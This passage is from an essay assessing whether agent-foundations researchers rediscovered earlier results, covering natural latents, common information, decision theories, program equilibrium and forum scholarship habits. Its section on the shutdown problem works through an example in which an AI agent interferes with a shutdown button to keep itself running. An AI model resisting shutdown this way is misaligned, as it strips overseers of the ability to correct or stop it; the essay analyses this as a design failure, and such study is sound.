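In a forum discussion, a physicist pointed out that the redundancy idea also resembles quantum Darwinism, the theory Wojciech Zurek and colleagues use to explain how observers can agree on definite facts in a quantum world. In this theory, an object's surroundings carry many copies of the same information about it. Two people across a room from each other can see the same chair, for example, even though each catches a different, tiny part of the light that bounces off it. The physicist, a former student of Zurek's, looks for variables that are recorded in many separate places, which is close to Wentworth's idea. But quantum Darwinism is a theory about physics and explains little about which concepts a mind would learn.

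Causal abstraction is the academic theory of when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues stated a basic condition in 2017. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a summary that fails this condition. In the textbook version, one kind of cholesterol harms the heart and another protects it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind went up.

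Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern showed in 2019 that this condition accepts some pairs of models that intuitively have little to do with each other, and they proposed stricter conditions. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction to neural networks in 2021. They copied internal values from a network's run on one input into its run on another and checked whether the output changed as a simple algorithm predicted.

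All this work uses interventions to test a summary that somebody has already proposed, whereas Wentworth's definitions pick out a summary from probabilities alone. Neither approach is a special case of the other, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists causal abstraction only as a related topic.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether categories such as gold and tigers are natural kinds, meaning real divisions in nature, or only human conventions. Wentworth's universality hypothesis is close to the first view, and it also covers artefacts such as cars, whose status as natural kinds is controversial. Richard Boyd argued around 1990 that many kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together, which is why you can infer something about a tiger's teeth from a glimpse of its stripes. His general idea resembles the redundancy hypothesis, but his account has no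 mathematics to compare.

### Two reviews from 2023

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, after discussing it with him. They separated the hypothesis into nine claims and wrote out full proofs of the telephone theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which Wentworth had published as sketches about a year and a half earlier. They also surveyed related work, including Gibbs sampling, the information bottleneck and natural kinds, and complained that Wentworth had engaged little with it.

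One of their criticisms was that mutual information doesn't reflect how a mind encodes what it knows. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function can contain all the information in the input and still be useless to anyone who needs the input. Two minds could therefore hold the same information without being able to understand each other.

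The definitions also depend on how you divide a system into variables. Suppose the positions of two particles have a joint normal distribution with equal spreads and a positive correlation. Knowing one position then helps you predict the other. But physicists also describe pairs of particles by their midpoint and the displacement between them. In this case those two variables are independent, so the redundancy disappears.

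Wentworth replied that there is a natural way to divide the world, because physical influences are local and no sensible description mixes patches of space that are far apart. Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable way to describe a large number of particles, and it does mix distant patches. Another reader asked where the number three fits in. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three things, but you can't discover this by examining any one of them.

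Wentworth also agreed that his results ignored encoding and that the theorems covered infinite limits, while useful abstractions are finite. For example, a gear's speed matters to somebody next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. He admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" in treating the claim about small summaries as nearly proven. The reviewers also worried that, almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis, no major experiments had followed. Wentworth had run some small ones but had not written them up. An attempt to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life had basically failed, while one on an image-generating network had worked quite well.

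Wentworth and the reviewers disagreed most about precision. Wentworth preferred to leave a proof as a sketch until he knew the right way to formalise it, and he thought academic incentives favour work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth. The reviewers thought that more precision would help him reach useful results sooner.

In a separate review, Nate Soares of MIRI called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming", though he shared Wentworth's goal and had pursued it himself some years before. One theorem about resampling worked only with infinitely many variables, and Soares could not see how to apply it to ordinary concepts such as windows, of which there are finitely many. He also objected that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a short summary of the data exists, when that is what needs explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great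 big gap in the current theorems".

### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since developed a definition that works for finite systems and tolerates errors. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the two with a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

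- Mediation: once you know Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ tell you nothing more about each other.
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two separate regions. You can measure it in either region, and the motions of the molecules in the two regions are otherwise almost unrelated.

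The main theorem is that anything you can work out from each observable separately is a function of any mediator. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose you can calculate the same quantity as *f*(*X*₁) and as *g*(*X*₂), and let *M* be any mediator. Given *M*, *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are independent, but they are always equal. A quantity that is independent of itself given *M* must be constant once *M* is fixed, so *M* determines it.

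If Alice uses a natural latent, it is therefore a function of whatever mediator Bob uses as his latent variable. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂, since both trivially meet the mediation condition. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

When mediation and redundancy hold only approximately, the theorem gives a bound. If *m* is the error in mediation and *r* the error in redundancy, both in bits, then knowing the mediator leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about the redundant quantity. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two runs of 1,000 flips and notes whether heads were in the majority in each. Knowing the second run leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The bias mediates exactly (*m* = 0), so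 by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

### Two old measures of what is shared

Information theorists had studied both conditions in the 1970s. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner asked for the largest variable that two people can each calculate with certainty from their own data. Its size is called the Gács–Körner common information, and the requirement that both people can calculate the variable is the exact redundancy condition. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked for the least information a variable can carry if knowing it makes two sets of data independent. That minimum is called Wyner's common information, and the requirement that the variable make the data independent is the exact mediation condition.

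*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a forum post written after the 2025 paper, makes the connection. Suppose Alice sees a fair random bit and Bob sees a copy that is wrong one time in ten. They share the following amounts:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.531 |
| Wyner's common information | 0.873 |

Only a constant function of Alice's bit is certain to match a function of Bob's, so the first measure is zero. Wyner's measure is larger than the mutual information because the best explanation adds a hidden bit that Alice and Bob each misread about 5 per cent of the time.

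The three amounts always come in this order, and an exact natural latent exists only when they are equal. A little noise can make them unequal. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an unrelated random bit replaces Bob's, the Gács–Körner measure falls from one bit to zero, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. Useful natural latents therefore have to be approximate, as Wentworth and Lorell say they usually are in practice.

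A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates how good the approximation can be. It measures each redundancy error by what one observable still tells you about Λ after you have seen the other. For any Λ, the two redundancy errors then add up to

I(Λ; *X*₁, *X*₂) − I(*X*₁; *X*₂) + mediation error.

Suppose Λ is the coin's bias and the observables are two runs of 1,000 flips. Together, the runs carry about 4.9 bits of information about the bias, and they share about 3.9 bits with each other. The mediation error is zero, so the redundancy errors add up to about one bit, or half a bit for each run. Longer runs do not remove this error, because a second run always doubles the data. But they give more information about the bias, so half a bit becomes a smaller fraction of the total.

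The sequel also finds the best possible compromise for two normally distributed quantities with correlation *ρ*. If Λ leaves a correlation of *s* between them unexplained, the larger redundancy error is at least

½ log₂((1 + *ρ*)/(1 + *s*)).

When the quantities are almost identical, this is half a bit for a perfect mediator. Allowing *s* to be one half reduces both kinds of error to about a fifth of a bit, and no choice of Λ can reduce both below that. The calculation relies on a result about Wyner's common information by Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar, so forum writers have already learned something new about natural latents from the older theory.

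### A failed proof and its replacement

The 2025 paper uses a stricter form of redundancy, in which each observable alone must nearly determine Λ. No finite number of flips determines a coin's exact bias, so only a rounded bias can meet this condition. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a natural latent exists in the looser sense, one that is nearly as good exists in the stricter sense. In *$500 Bounty Problem*, they offered a reward for a proof. They later announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

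Two outside researchers, Alfred and Jeremy, worked through that proof to learn from it and found a fatal flaw after about twenty hours. Their *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples, strengthened with Lorell's help, in which one step of the proof produces unlimited error. They still believed the conjecture. In computer searches over variables with two or three values, the best strict latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best loose one. A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026, under the old title with "Redux" in front. The theorems about Alice and Bob did not depend on the conjecture, though the forum announcement of *Natural Latents* had given the first proof as the reason for adopting the stricter definition.

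### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation" (2025) covers many latent variables at once. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk must fetch every notebook whose label lists any of those questions. A good set of notebooks minimizes the amount of text the clerk fetches.

Suppose the answers to questions A and B share one bit, and each answer also has one private bit. If one notebook holds everything, the clerk fetches three bits for a visitor who asks only A, when two would be enough. If each question has its own complete notebook, the clerk fetches four bits for a visitor who asks both, when three would be enough. The best arrangement has one notebook for the shared bit, labelled with both questions, and one for each private bit. The clerk then never fetches more than the answers require,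 which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. The shared bit is also an exact natural latent.

Eisenstat proved that any two good condensations of the same data contain approximately corresponding concepts. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) showed that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent, which one can recover from all but one of the observables. They also showed that Eisenstat's theorem includes, as a special case, the result that two exact natural latents of the same observables determine each other.

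According to Gillen and Chiang, Eisenstat's paper notes that its motivation is similar to Wentworth's. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and would rather explain agreement between different agents without assuming that there is one correct description. Eisenstat's mathematics does not yet reflect this difference, since it too picks out a correct set of latent variables when its conditions hold. Condensation also does not account for the amount of computation required, and some data have no good condensation.

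### The four tests, piece by piece

The charge of reinvention is stronger for some parts of this work than for others:

| Piece | Closest earlier work | Is it the same? | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | Minimal sufficient statistics, Doob's theorem | It follows from them | A link to how influence fades with distance |
| Generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem | The original theorem | No, it extends it | Measurements that depend on each other |
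| Resampling | Gibbs sampling | The procedure is the same | A use for what never washes out |
| Natural latents | Gács–Körner and Wyner common information | Each exact condition is the same | The guarantee of translation, with error bounds |
| Universality hypothesis | Natural kinds | Only the theme is shared | Mathematical conditions for agreement |
| Condensation | Natural latents | No, it is more general | Many latent variables at once |

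Wentworth acknowledged the sources of the generalised theorem and the resampling procedure, so neither is reinvention. The redundancy condition is much better described as reinvention. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper introduces it as probably new to readers, and none of the paper's five references covers sufficient statistics, the information bottleneck or common information. The paper cites W. V. Quine on theories that make the same predictions, Judea Pearl on causal graphs, and three works on neural networks.

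The missing work was easy to find. In *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank*, Braun, Jain and colleagues (2016) credit Wyner with introducing common information and describe its recent revival in a different branch of mathematics. Machine-learning researchers Kleinman, Achille and colleagues had already presented a way to estimate a version of Gács and Körner's measure from data samples in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*.

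Knowing this literature would probably have saved Wentworth time. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes a good treatment of approximation as a major piece that had been missing, and the older measures show why exact definitions are fragile. Kleinman and colleagues' method might also have helped with the experiments that the 2023 reviewers wanted. The guarantee that Alice can express her concept in Bob's terms does add to the older work, even though its proof is short. Gács, Körner and Wyner were studying communication and did not ask when two minds must share a concept.

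## The defence that the questions were different

Gács, Körner and Wyner published the exact conditions for a natural latent about fifty years before Wentworth and Lorell did, but they were studying communication. Supporters of agent foundations use this sort of observation as a general defence. They say that earlier researchers may have had much of the mathematics but were asking different questions.

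The defence consists of three claims, and someone could accept any of them and reject the rest. Soares and Fallenstein, in their technical agenda for MIRI, held that academic work on rational choice had not answered the question facing someone who builds an agent. Dai held that the ingredients of UDT were known but that no academic had combined them. Garrabrant held that reading old mathematics as a description of agents leads to new questions.

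### What a builder needs to know

Soares and Fallenstein confined their agenda to "uncrowded" problems, which few other people were studying. They left out program verification, which means proving that software does what it should, because an active community was already working on it. Decision theory seems crowded too, since they trace its study back to Pascal, but they included it because they thought nobody had solved the builder's version of the problem. A builder needs a procedure that takes a description of a world, an agent inside it and some preferences, and identifies the best action available to that agent.

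This is harder than it may sound. The agent could imagine each action in turn and pick the one with the best result, but like FDT, that procedure needs a rule for what "would happen" if a program took an action that it doesn't in fact take. The builder also has to decide what counts as a copy of the program. It might be the same algorithm in a different programming language, or a program that does the same thing only 98 per cent of the time. A programmer has to specify these details, which a philosopher can leave vague.

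Soares and Fallenstein compare what they wanted to do for intelligent agents to what Claude Shannon did for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine can calculate because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by tracing every possible line of play to its end and working backwards. No computer can trace every line, but programmers need the idea to understand what their shortcuts approximate.

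### Deconfusion

Soares later called this kind of work "deconfusion" in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), by which he meant roughly making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty, he had learned the concepts that resolve the puzzle, which Georg Cantor and other mathematicians had worked out. If you remove the even numbers from the counting numbers, infinitely many are left, but if you remove every number above 8, only eight are left, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value.

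Soares hoped deconfusion would give later developers a clearer view of the problem, but he did not promise that it would directly show anyone how to build a safe AI. Logical induction, for instance, gave him "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics. He expected most outsiders to find the work of academic interest only, and he admitted that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments.

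Deconfusion is a reasonable aim, but it does little to justify reinvention. Soares could resolve his confusion about infinity by learning set theory from others, without inventing it himself. He says himself that deconfusion can pass from one person to another. If the aim is to have clear concepts, learning one from an old paper works as well as developing a new one and usually takes less time.

### Normative, descriptive and constructive decision theory

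The philosopher Elliott Thornley has given the builder's question a more precise place. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, divides decision theory into three branches:

- Descriptive decision theory studies how actual agents behave.
- Normative decision theory studies how rational agents behave.
- Constructive decision theory studies how we want artificial agents to behave, and how we can create agents that behave that way.

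Thornley (2025) describes the constructive branch as borrowing "from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering".

Psychologists could find out how many people would pay Omega in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, philosophers can ask whether a rational person would pay, and engineers can ask whether to build an AI that pays. The answers may differ. For example, a causal decision theorist can consistently believe that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but should build a machine that takes only one. If the predictor will examine the machine after you have built it, your design causes the prediction, so building the machine that takes one box is the right choice under causal decision theory.

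But the questions overlap. Suppose the predictor studied the builder instead of the machine, and last year either filled the box or left it empty. A builder who follows CDT will consider the contents fixed and design the machine to take both boxes from this predictor. A builder who follows FDT may treat the prediction and the design as outputs of the same reasoning, and design the machine to take only one. Builders need a standard for comparing designs, and choosing one raises the philosophers' problem again.

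### A button nobody should touch

Thornley's main example of constructive decision theory is a problem that Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Suppose that people will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to stop them and 0.9 if it tries to make them press it. The agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, trying to stop people from pressing it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and trying to make them press it is worth 4.6. The agent therefore interferes to keep itself running. If it valued shutting down at 10 and carrying on at 4, it would interfere to get itself shut down.

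Thornley proves that this happens under much weaker conditions than maximising expected utility. The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference between the two outcomes, but a second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. For example, if an agent is indifferent between shutting down and making 100 cups of coffee, and prefers making 101 cups to 100, it must prefer making 101 cups to shutting down.

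A third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of value today by interfering, but raises tomorrow's expected value from 7 to 9.4. It will interfere if it gives tomorrow more than about 42 per cent of the weight it gives today. A more patient agent will give up more to control the button, but an agent without patience is no use for long tasks.

These theorems help a designer because any agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of their conditions. Thornley proposes asking, for each condition, whether engineers could train a useful agent to break it and whether that would help. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines the assumptions, including the assumption that the agent cares about attempts to manipulate the button only for their results. Some natural solutions reject this assumption. In the example, an agent that disliked interfering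 by 3 units would value preventing the press at only 6.4, and would leave the button alone.

### New combinations and new readings

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT much as Dai defended UDT. They grant that people had known since 1978 that an agent could do better than both CDT and EDT, simply by following CDT on some days and EDT on others. They write that their contribution is "a single simple decision rule" that does better than both without special adjustments.

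They illustrate the rule with an imaginary disease. A lesion makes people want to smoke and also tends to give them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining would not prevent cancer. The simplest version of EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, but taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor models your decision function and the lesion doesn't. Neither standard theory, in its simplest form, recommends both choices.

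A combination of old ideas is nearly always new if you describe it in enough detail, so its newness doesn't count for much. This combination at least gives different recommendations from the theories it is meant to replace, though it is less clear whether they are better. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists are content to take both boxes, and that defenders of EDT argue that cases like the lesion would have to be highly unusual.

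Garrabrant's defence is more modest, because it claims only a new reading of Chu spaces. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he writes that this reading "highlights different mathematical questions". One such question is what happens when an agent can both ensure an event and observe whether it occurs. The event must then be inevitable. For example, if an agent can both guarantee rain and observe whether it rains, it will always rain. This follows because an observable event contains either all of a column or none of it. If the agent can also ensure the event, the event contains a whole row. That row crosses every column, so the event contains every column too.

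Altair's *Agent foundations* offers some support for this defence. Altair writes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are right for studying agents, so choosing an object is part of the research. A critic replies in the comments that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, and that only contact with real agents, such as people and current AI models, can show that researchers have chosen well.

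### What critics reply

The defence that builders ask a different question fits FDT badly, because Yudkowsky and Soares did not present it only as advice to builders. In their abstract, they offer a "normative principle for action" and promise to justify FDT as "a normative theory of decision-making". MacAskill made a related complaint in 2019. Ethicists distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that does the most good but still advise people to keep their promises without calculating. CDT and EDT are usually proposed as criteria. If FDT is a procedure for machines, it doesn't compete with them, so it makes little sense to argue that it beats them.

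Some supporters of FDT answer that the two questions are the same, since a good decision is good whether a brain or a computer makes it. They may be right, but then they can't also use the difference between the questions as a defence, and the philosophers' earlier answers count as prior work.

Schwarz argues that which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to collect the most utility over its lifetime depends on the environment. If somebody were determined to punish agents that use FDT, for example, a wise engineer would not build one.

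Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to exclude such cases as unfair. They think it is fair to reward or punish agents for predictions of what they will do, but not for the way they decide. This restriction is sensible when comparing standards of rationality, but an engineer has to account for punishers if they exist. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box gets $979,000 more on average than one that takes both. If each meeting with a punisher cost an FDT agent $1 million, and punishers were as common as Newcomb predictors, the agent would lose slightly more than it gained. The appeal to fairness therefore applies only to the normative question, and anyone defending FDT as engineering has to show that punishers are rare.

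Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows CDT and has different desires. For example, a blackmail victim might stand to lose 100 units if a secret came out, and be able to pay 10 to keep it. If the victim's pride makes ruining the blackmailer worth 95, refusing means a net loss of only 5, so CDT recommends it. A blackmailer who knows this will look for someone else. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. An AI whose code other people can copy and test might meet them more often, so on this point Yudkowsky and Soares may have the better answer to the builder's question.

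The builder's question was not new either. For the idea of designing agents through their desires, Schwarz recommends the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), in which evolution takes the place of the designer. Skyrms studies which rules of behaviour spread when the more successful ones leave more copies. Suppose some prisoners always stay silent and others always confess, and each meets its own type with probability *p*. With the prison sentences from Schwarz's example, silence spreads if *p* is above about 71 per cent, which is the same condition under which silence is the better choice for an FDT agent with an imperfect clone.

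Economists had asked what sort of agent to appoint. John Vickers showed in 1985 that the owner of a firm can gain by hiring a manager who cares about something other than profit. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 4 units and earns 4 × 4 = 16. If one owner visibly hires a manager who values sales enough to sell 6 units, the rival's best reply is to sell 3, and the first firm earns 6 × 3 = 18. The gain depends on the rival knowing what kind of manager it faces, much as a one-boxer's gain depends on the predictor. By 1995, computer scientists working on bounded optimality were asking which program to choose rather than which act.

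Critics can accept that a question is new and still object to the missing references. Altair compares agent foundations to the theory of computation, and suggests that Alan Turing developed that theory to build better computers. A reader replied that Turing's 1936 paper set out to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Engineers later used the result for quite different purposes, but it was still Turing's result. Similarly, Tai asked a medical question about glucose, but the answer was still the trapezoidal rule.

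### When a new question makes a difference

The defence succeeds only if the new question changes something in the answer. The new question might require a different definition, lead to a theorem that nobody working on the old question had a reason to prove, or reverse a conclusion about what to do.

The shutdown problem meets this condition. Several of Thornley's assumptions are standard in decision theory, such as that agents have transitive preferences and plan by working backwards from later choices. But somebody who only wanted to know what is rational would have little reason to look for a trade-off between patience and leaving the shutdown button alone. The verdict also changes, since preventing shutdown may be right by the agent's own standards but is the failure the builder wants to avoid. Thornley still cites related work despite asking a different question, listing a dozen earlier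 papers on the problem and explaining how the new theorems go beyond those of Soares and colleagues.

Garrabrant's definition of ensuring does not meet the condition. Moulin and Peleg asked what a group of voters could force, and Garrabrant asked what an agent could force, but both needed an option that guarantees the result whatever everyone else does. Applying the idea to agents and AI did not change the definition. The theorem about inevitable events may still come from the new reading, since it depends on observing as well as ensuring. The defence can therefore hold for one part of a piece of work and fail for another.

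## What the cases show about how the field reads and publishes

Agent foundations researchers could have looked for earlier results even when their questions were new, but they often looked late or in the wrong place, partly because of how they work. They publish much of their research on forums without referees, like to coin names, and tend to leave surveying earlier work to later co-authors or critics.

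### Searching under the wrong name

In July 2012 Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, described a rediscovery he had taken part in. Forum members had been studying programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. The simplest one cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by rewriting its program to defect, because the programs would no longer match and the other would defect too.

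Slepnev's post, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* (2012), reports that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had published the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. A 2009 paper by Lance Fortnow contained an analogue of a proposal that Benja Fallenstein had made on the forum. Slepnev had searched for such work but used the wrong keywords. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who searched at his request, didn't find it either. Slepnev eventually found it while looking for something else, and wrote that the episode gave him a "mini-crisis of faith" and a new appreciation of academia.

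A commenter suggested that people learn the right keywords by joining a research group and listening to its members talk at the blackboard. Someone who learns only from books misses these discussions, and that explains many of the field's omissions better than laziness does. For example, a person wondering what an agent can guarantee would be unlikely to search for "effectivity functions".

Forum writers did add a sturdier kind of program to the work on program equilibrium. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Programs that compare texts, by contrast, defect if one text has an extra space. Let *C* be the statement that two proof-searching programs both cooperate. If *C* is provable, each program can find the proof it needs, so both cooperate and *C* is true. The programs' theory can prove this implication, written □*C* → *C*, where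 □*C* means that *C* is provable. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves *C*, so the programs cooperate even if their texts differ.

As far as Slepnev knew, academics had not found this version. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and several colleagues published it in 2014 with "program equilibrium" in the title, and people in the field still use the academic name, as in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

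### New names and missing referees

Coining a name makes the keyword problem worse, because specialists who search for their own term won't find the new work. Garrabrant renamed Chu spaces deliberately, to mark a new interpretation, and said so. Other names spread without any such notice. LessWrong users speak of "conservation of expected evidence", which textbooks call the law of iterated expectations. Under this law, the average of the probabilities you might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the probability you hold now. If a forecast has a 40 per cent chance of raising your probability of rain to 60 per cent, and otherwise lowers it to 10 per cent, your probability now must be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 per cent.

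A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum listed this as a reinvention. Another replied that it was only a new label, since LessWrong writers surely hadn't rediscovered the theorem from scratch. A third admitted that forum jargon is often so memorable that the academic term is hard to recall, even for an idea first learned elsewhere. Relabeling a result does less harm than reinventing it, but it makes the older literature just as hard to find.

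In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers of the Iliad conferences report that some academics regard alignment research as sloppy and "often re-inventing the wheel", while some alignment researchers regard academic work as slow, incremental and prone to avoiding hard problems. The organisers see "substantial truth in many of these criticisms". They also explain that abstract, long-term work has stayed on forums partly because no journal or conference suited it.

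They write that a good journal makes authors compare their work with the existing literature. On a forum, it is no one's job to insist on this, and readers may not reward it. One regular contributor has the impression that a comprehensive literature review lowers a LessWrong post's score.

Referees only partly solve the problem, because they can recognise earlier work only if they know it. Schwarz named Gauthier and Fisher in his report on functional decision theory, but the manuscript of the paper a journal later accepted still does not mention Fisher. Tai's paper on glucose curves appeared in a refereed medical journal.

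### Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in 2011

LessWrong users argued about these habits early on. In January 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became MIRI's director later that year, posted *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship*, which advised readers to "Catch up before you speak up." He pointed to formal epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies belief, induction and choice mathematically. These topics were central to the forum, but in his experience most of its readers had never heard of the field. He suggested starting with an introductory textbook, Wikipedia and a specialist encyclopedia. For many questions, this would take an afternoon or two.

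Muehlhauser also criticised a post in which Yudkowsky tried to explain procrastination from his own experience without first summarising the research. A commenter who read the summary Muehlhauser recommended found it vague, because it divided procrastinators into types such as "tense-afraid" without saying precisely how to recognise them. So someone who reads the research first may still learn little from it.

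The argument sharpened in March, when Muehlhauser posted *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011). Yudkowsky had written that he knew of no central store of philosophy that explains thinking in scientific terms. Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers did this, and that much of the forum's outlook matched the naturalism of W. V. Quine, who treated philosophy as continuous with science and the theory of knowledge as part of psychology. He did not recommend reading Quine, though, because he thought most people would learn more from statistics, AI and cognitive science.

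Yudkowsky answered that he had invented his positions when he needed them and looked up the closest positions in philosophy afterwards. He said the philosophers' versions were never quite right for his purpose, and that "some wheels are simple enough that they're cheaper to reinvent". He also considered philosophy a sick discipline in which people preferred arguing about problems to solving them, and he asked for examples of what it could do.

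Muehlhauser gave about twenty examples of philosophy, including Alfred Tarski's theory of truth and Judea Pearl's work on causation. Yudkowsky credited Tarski's work to mathematics and Pearl's to AI. He allowed that philosophers had done interesting work on Newcomb's problem, but said they could not solve it. One reader protested that Yudkowsky was defining philosophy as whatever he disliked.

The protest was fair, but the classification doesn't matter much to the charge of reinvention, because an earlier result counts whichever department produced it. Moulin and Peleg were economists and mathematicians, Gács and Körner were information theorists, and Peters and his colleagues worked on machine learning. Distrust of philosophy might explain why Yudkowsky and Soares gave Gauthier so little space, but not why other researchers missed work in the technical fields that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser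 both recommended.

The two men ended on fairly good terms. Muehlhauser agreed that reinventing a result is sometimes easier than looking it up, but added that this isn't always true. Under his direction, MIRI interviewed outside researchers such as Orseau and Steunebrink and held the workshop for which Weaver wrote his reply to the tiling paper.

### Wentworth on academic incentives

In 2023 Wentworth offered a different defence of working outside academic norms. Replying to the three reviewers of his natural abstractions research, he argued that academics have an incentive to make their work more defensible than is best for finding the truth. A theorist may add an arbitrary formal definition just to turn a sketch into a complete proof, even if the definition fits reality badly. An experimenter may aim for a result no one can dispute instead of the one that would teach them the most.

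Erik Jenner, one of the reviewers, partly agreed. He had put things into his own papers that only made them easier to defend. But he warned that people can think about important problems for a long time without producing anything others can use. Wentworth conceded that extending his results to finite systems had been harder than he expected.

Wentworth's argument against premature formality is good, but it isn't a reason to skip the literature. Looking for earlier results helps find the truth, often quickly. For example, reading about the measures of common information from the 1970s would have shown him how fragile exact definitions are.

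### What reading costs and what it saves

Reading does take time. Muehlhauser reported in 2011 that he had needed about 40 hours to find and read or skim 90 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, then a small and recent field. An older subject would take far longer. A researcher in agent foundations may need to check five or six such subjects, and most of what they find will be useless.

Reading can also entrench a bad way of framing a problem. A commenter under Muehlhauser's March post argued that philosophy makes progress when people work out the consequences of their assumptions in relative isolation. The commenter said this leads to mistakes and reinventions, but also to new ideas, and that "premature engagement can minimize all three". The programs that cooperate by proof may be an example, because forum writers had the idea before they knew of Tennenholtz's paper, but this is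 weak evidence, since they might have reached it sooner by starting from that paper. Nobody can identify an idea that someone failed to have because they read too much, so this harm is hard to document even if it is large.

The harm from not reading is easier to document. Feferman's 1962 article contained the argument that settled a question Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had left open. In the 2011 exchange, Yudkowsky recalled that most philosophers before Pearl had dismissed causality as an illusion created by correlation. A reader corrected him, pointing to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's work on counterfactuals, which Pearl himself cites. These losses were small, and none of the disputed work clearly supports critics' occasional suggestion that researchers wasted years on known results. Wentworth had studied abstraction for about five years before forum writers connected natural latents with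 common information, but he spent much of that time on other parts of the theory.

Researchers the field has lost as allies are harder to count. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, has described an economist who published a paper on AI alignment and then posted about it on LessWrong. According to Hadfield-Menell, readers attacked the paper's assumptions without engaging with what followed from them, and as far as he knows the economist never returned to the subject. He did not name the economist, so nobody else can check the story.

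Hadfield-Menell had a similar complaint about his own work, a model in which a robot helps a person while uncertain about what that person wants. He meant it as a language for analysing alignment problems, but many readers treated it as a failed solution. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on the model, and that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his view there. Habryka also blamed a co-author, Stuart Russell, for presenting the model in public as something close to a solution. Lawrence Chan, who had worked with both sides, said that Hadfield-Menell had explained his intention to several people in person, and Chan regretted not writing it up himself. Forum users had clearly read the work, but they misunderstood it. Even so, the dispute suggests how a field can lose specialists who might have pointed out earlier results.

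### How common rediscovery is

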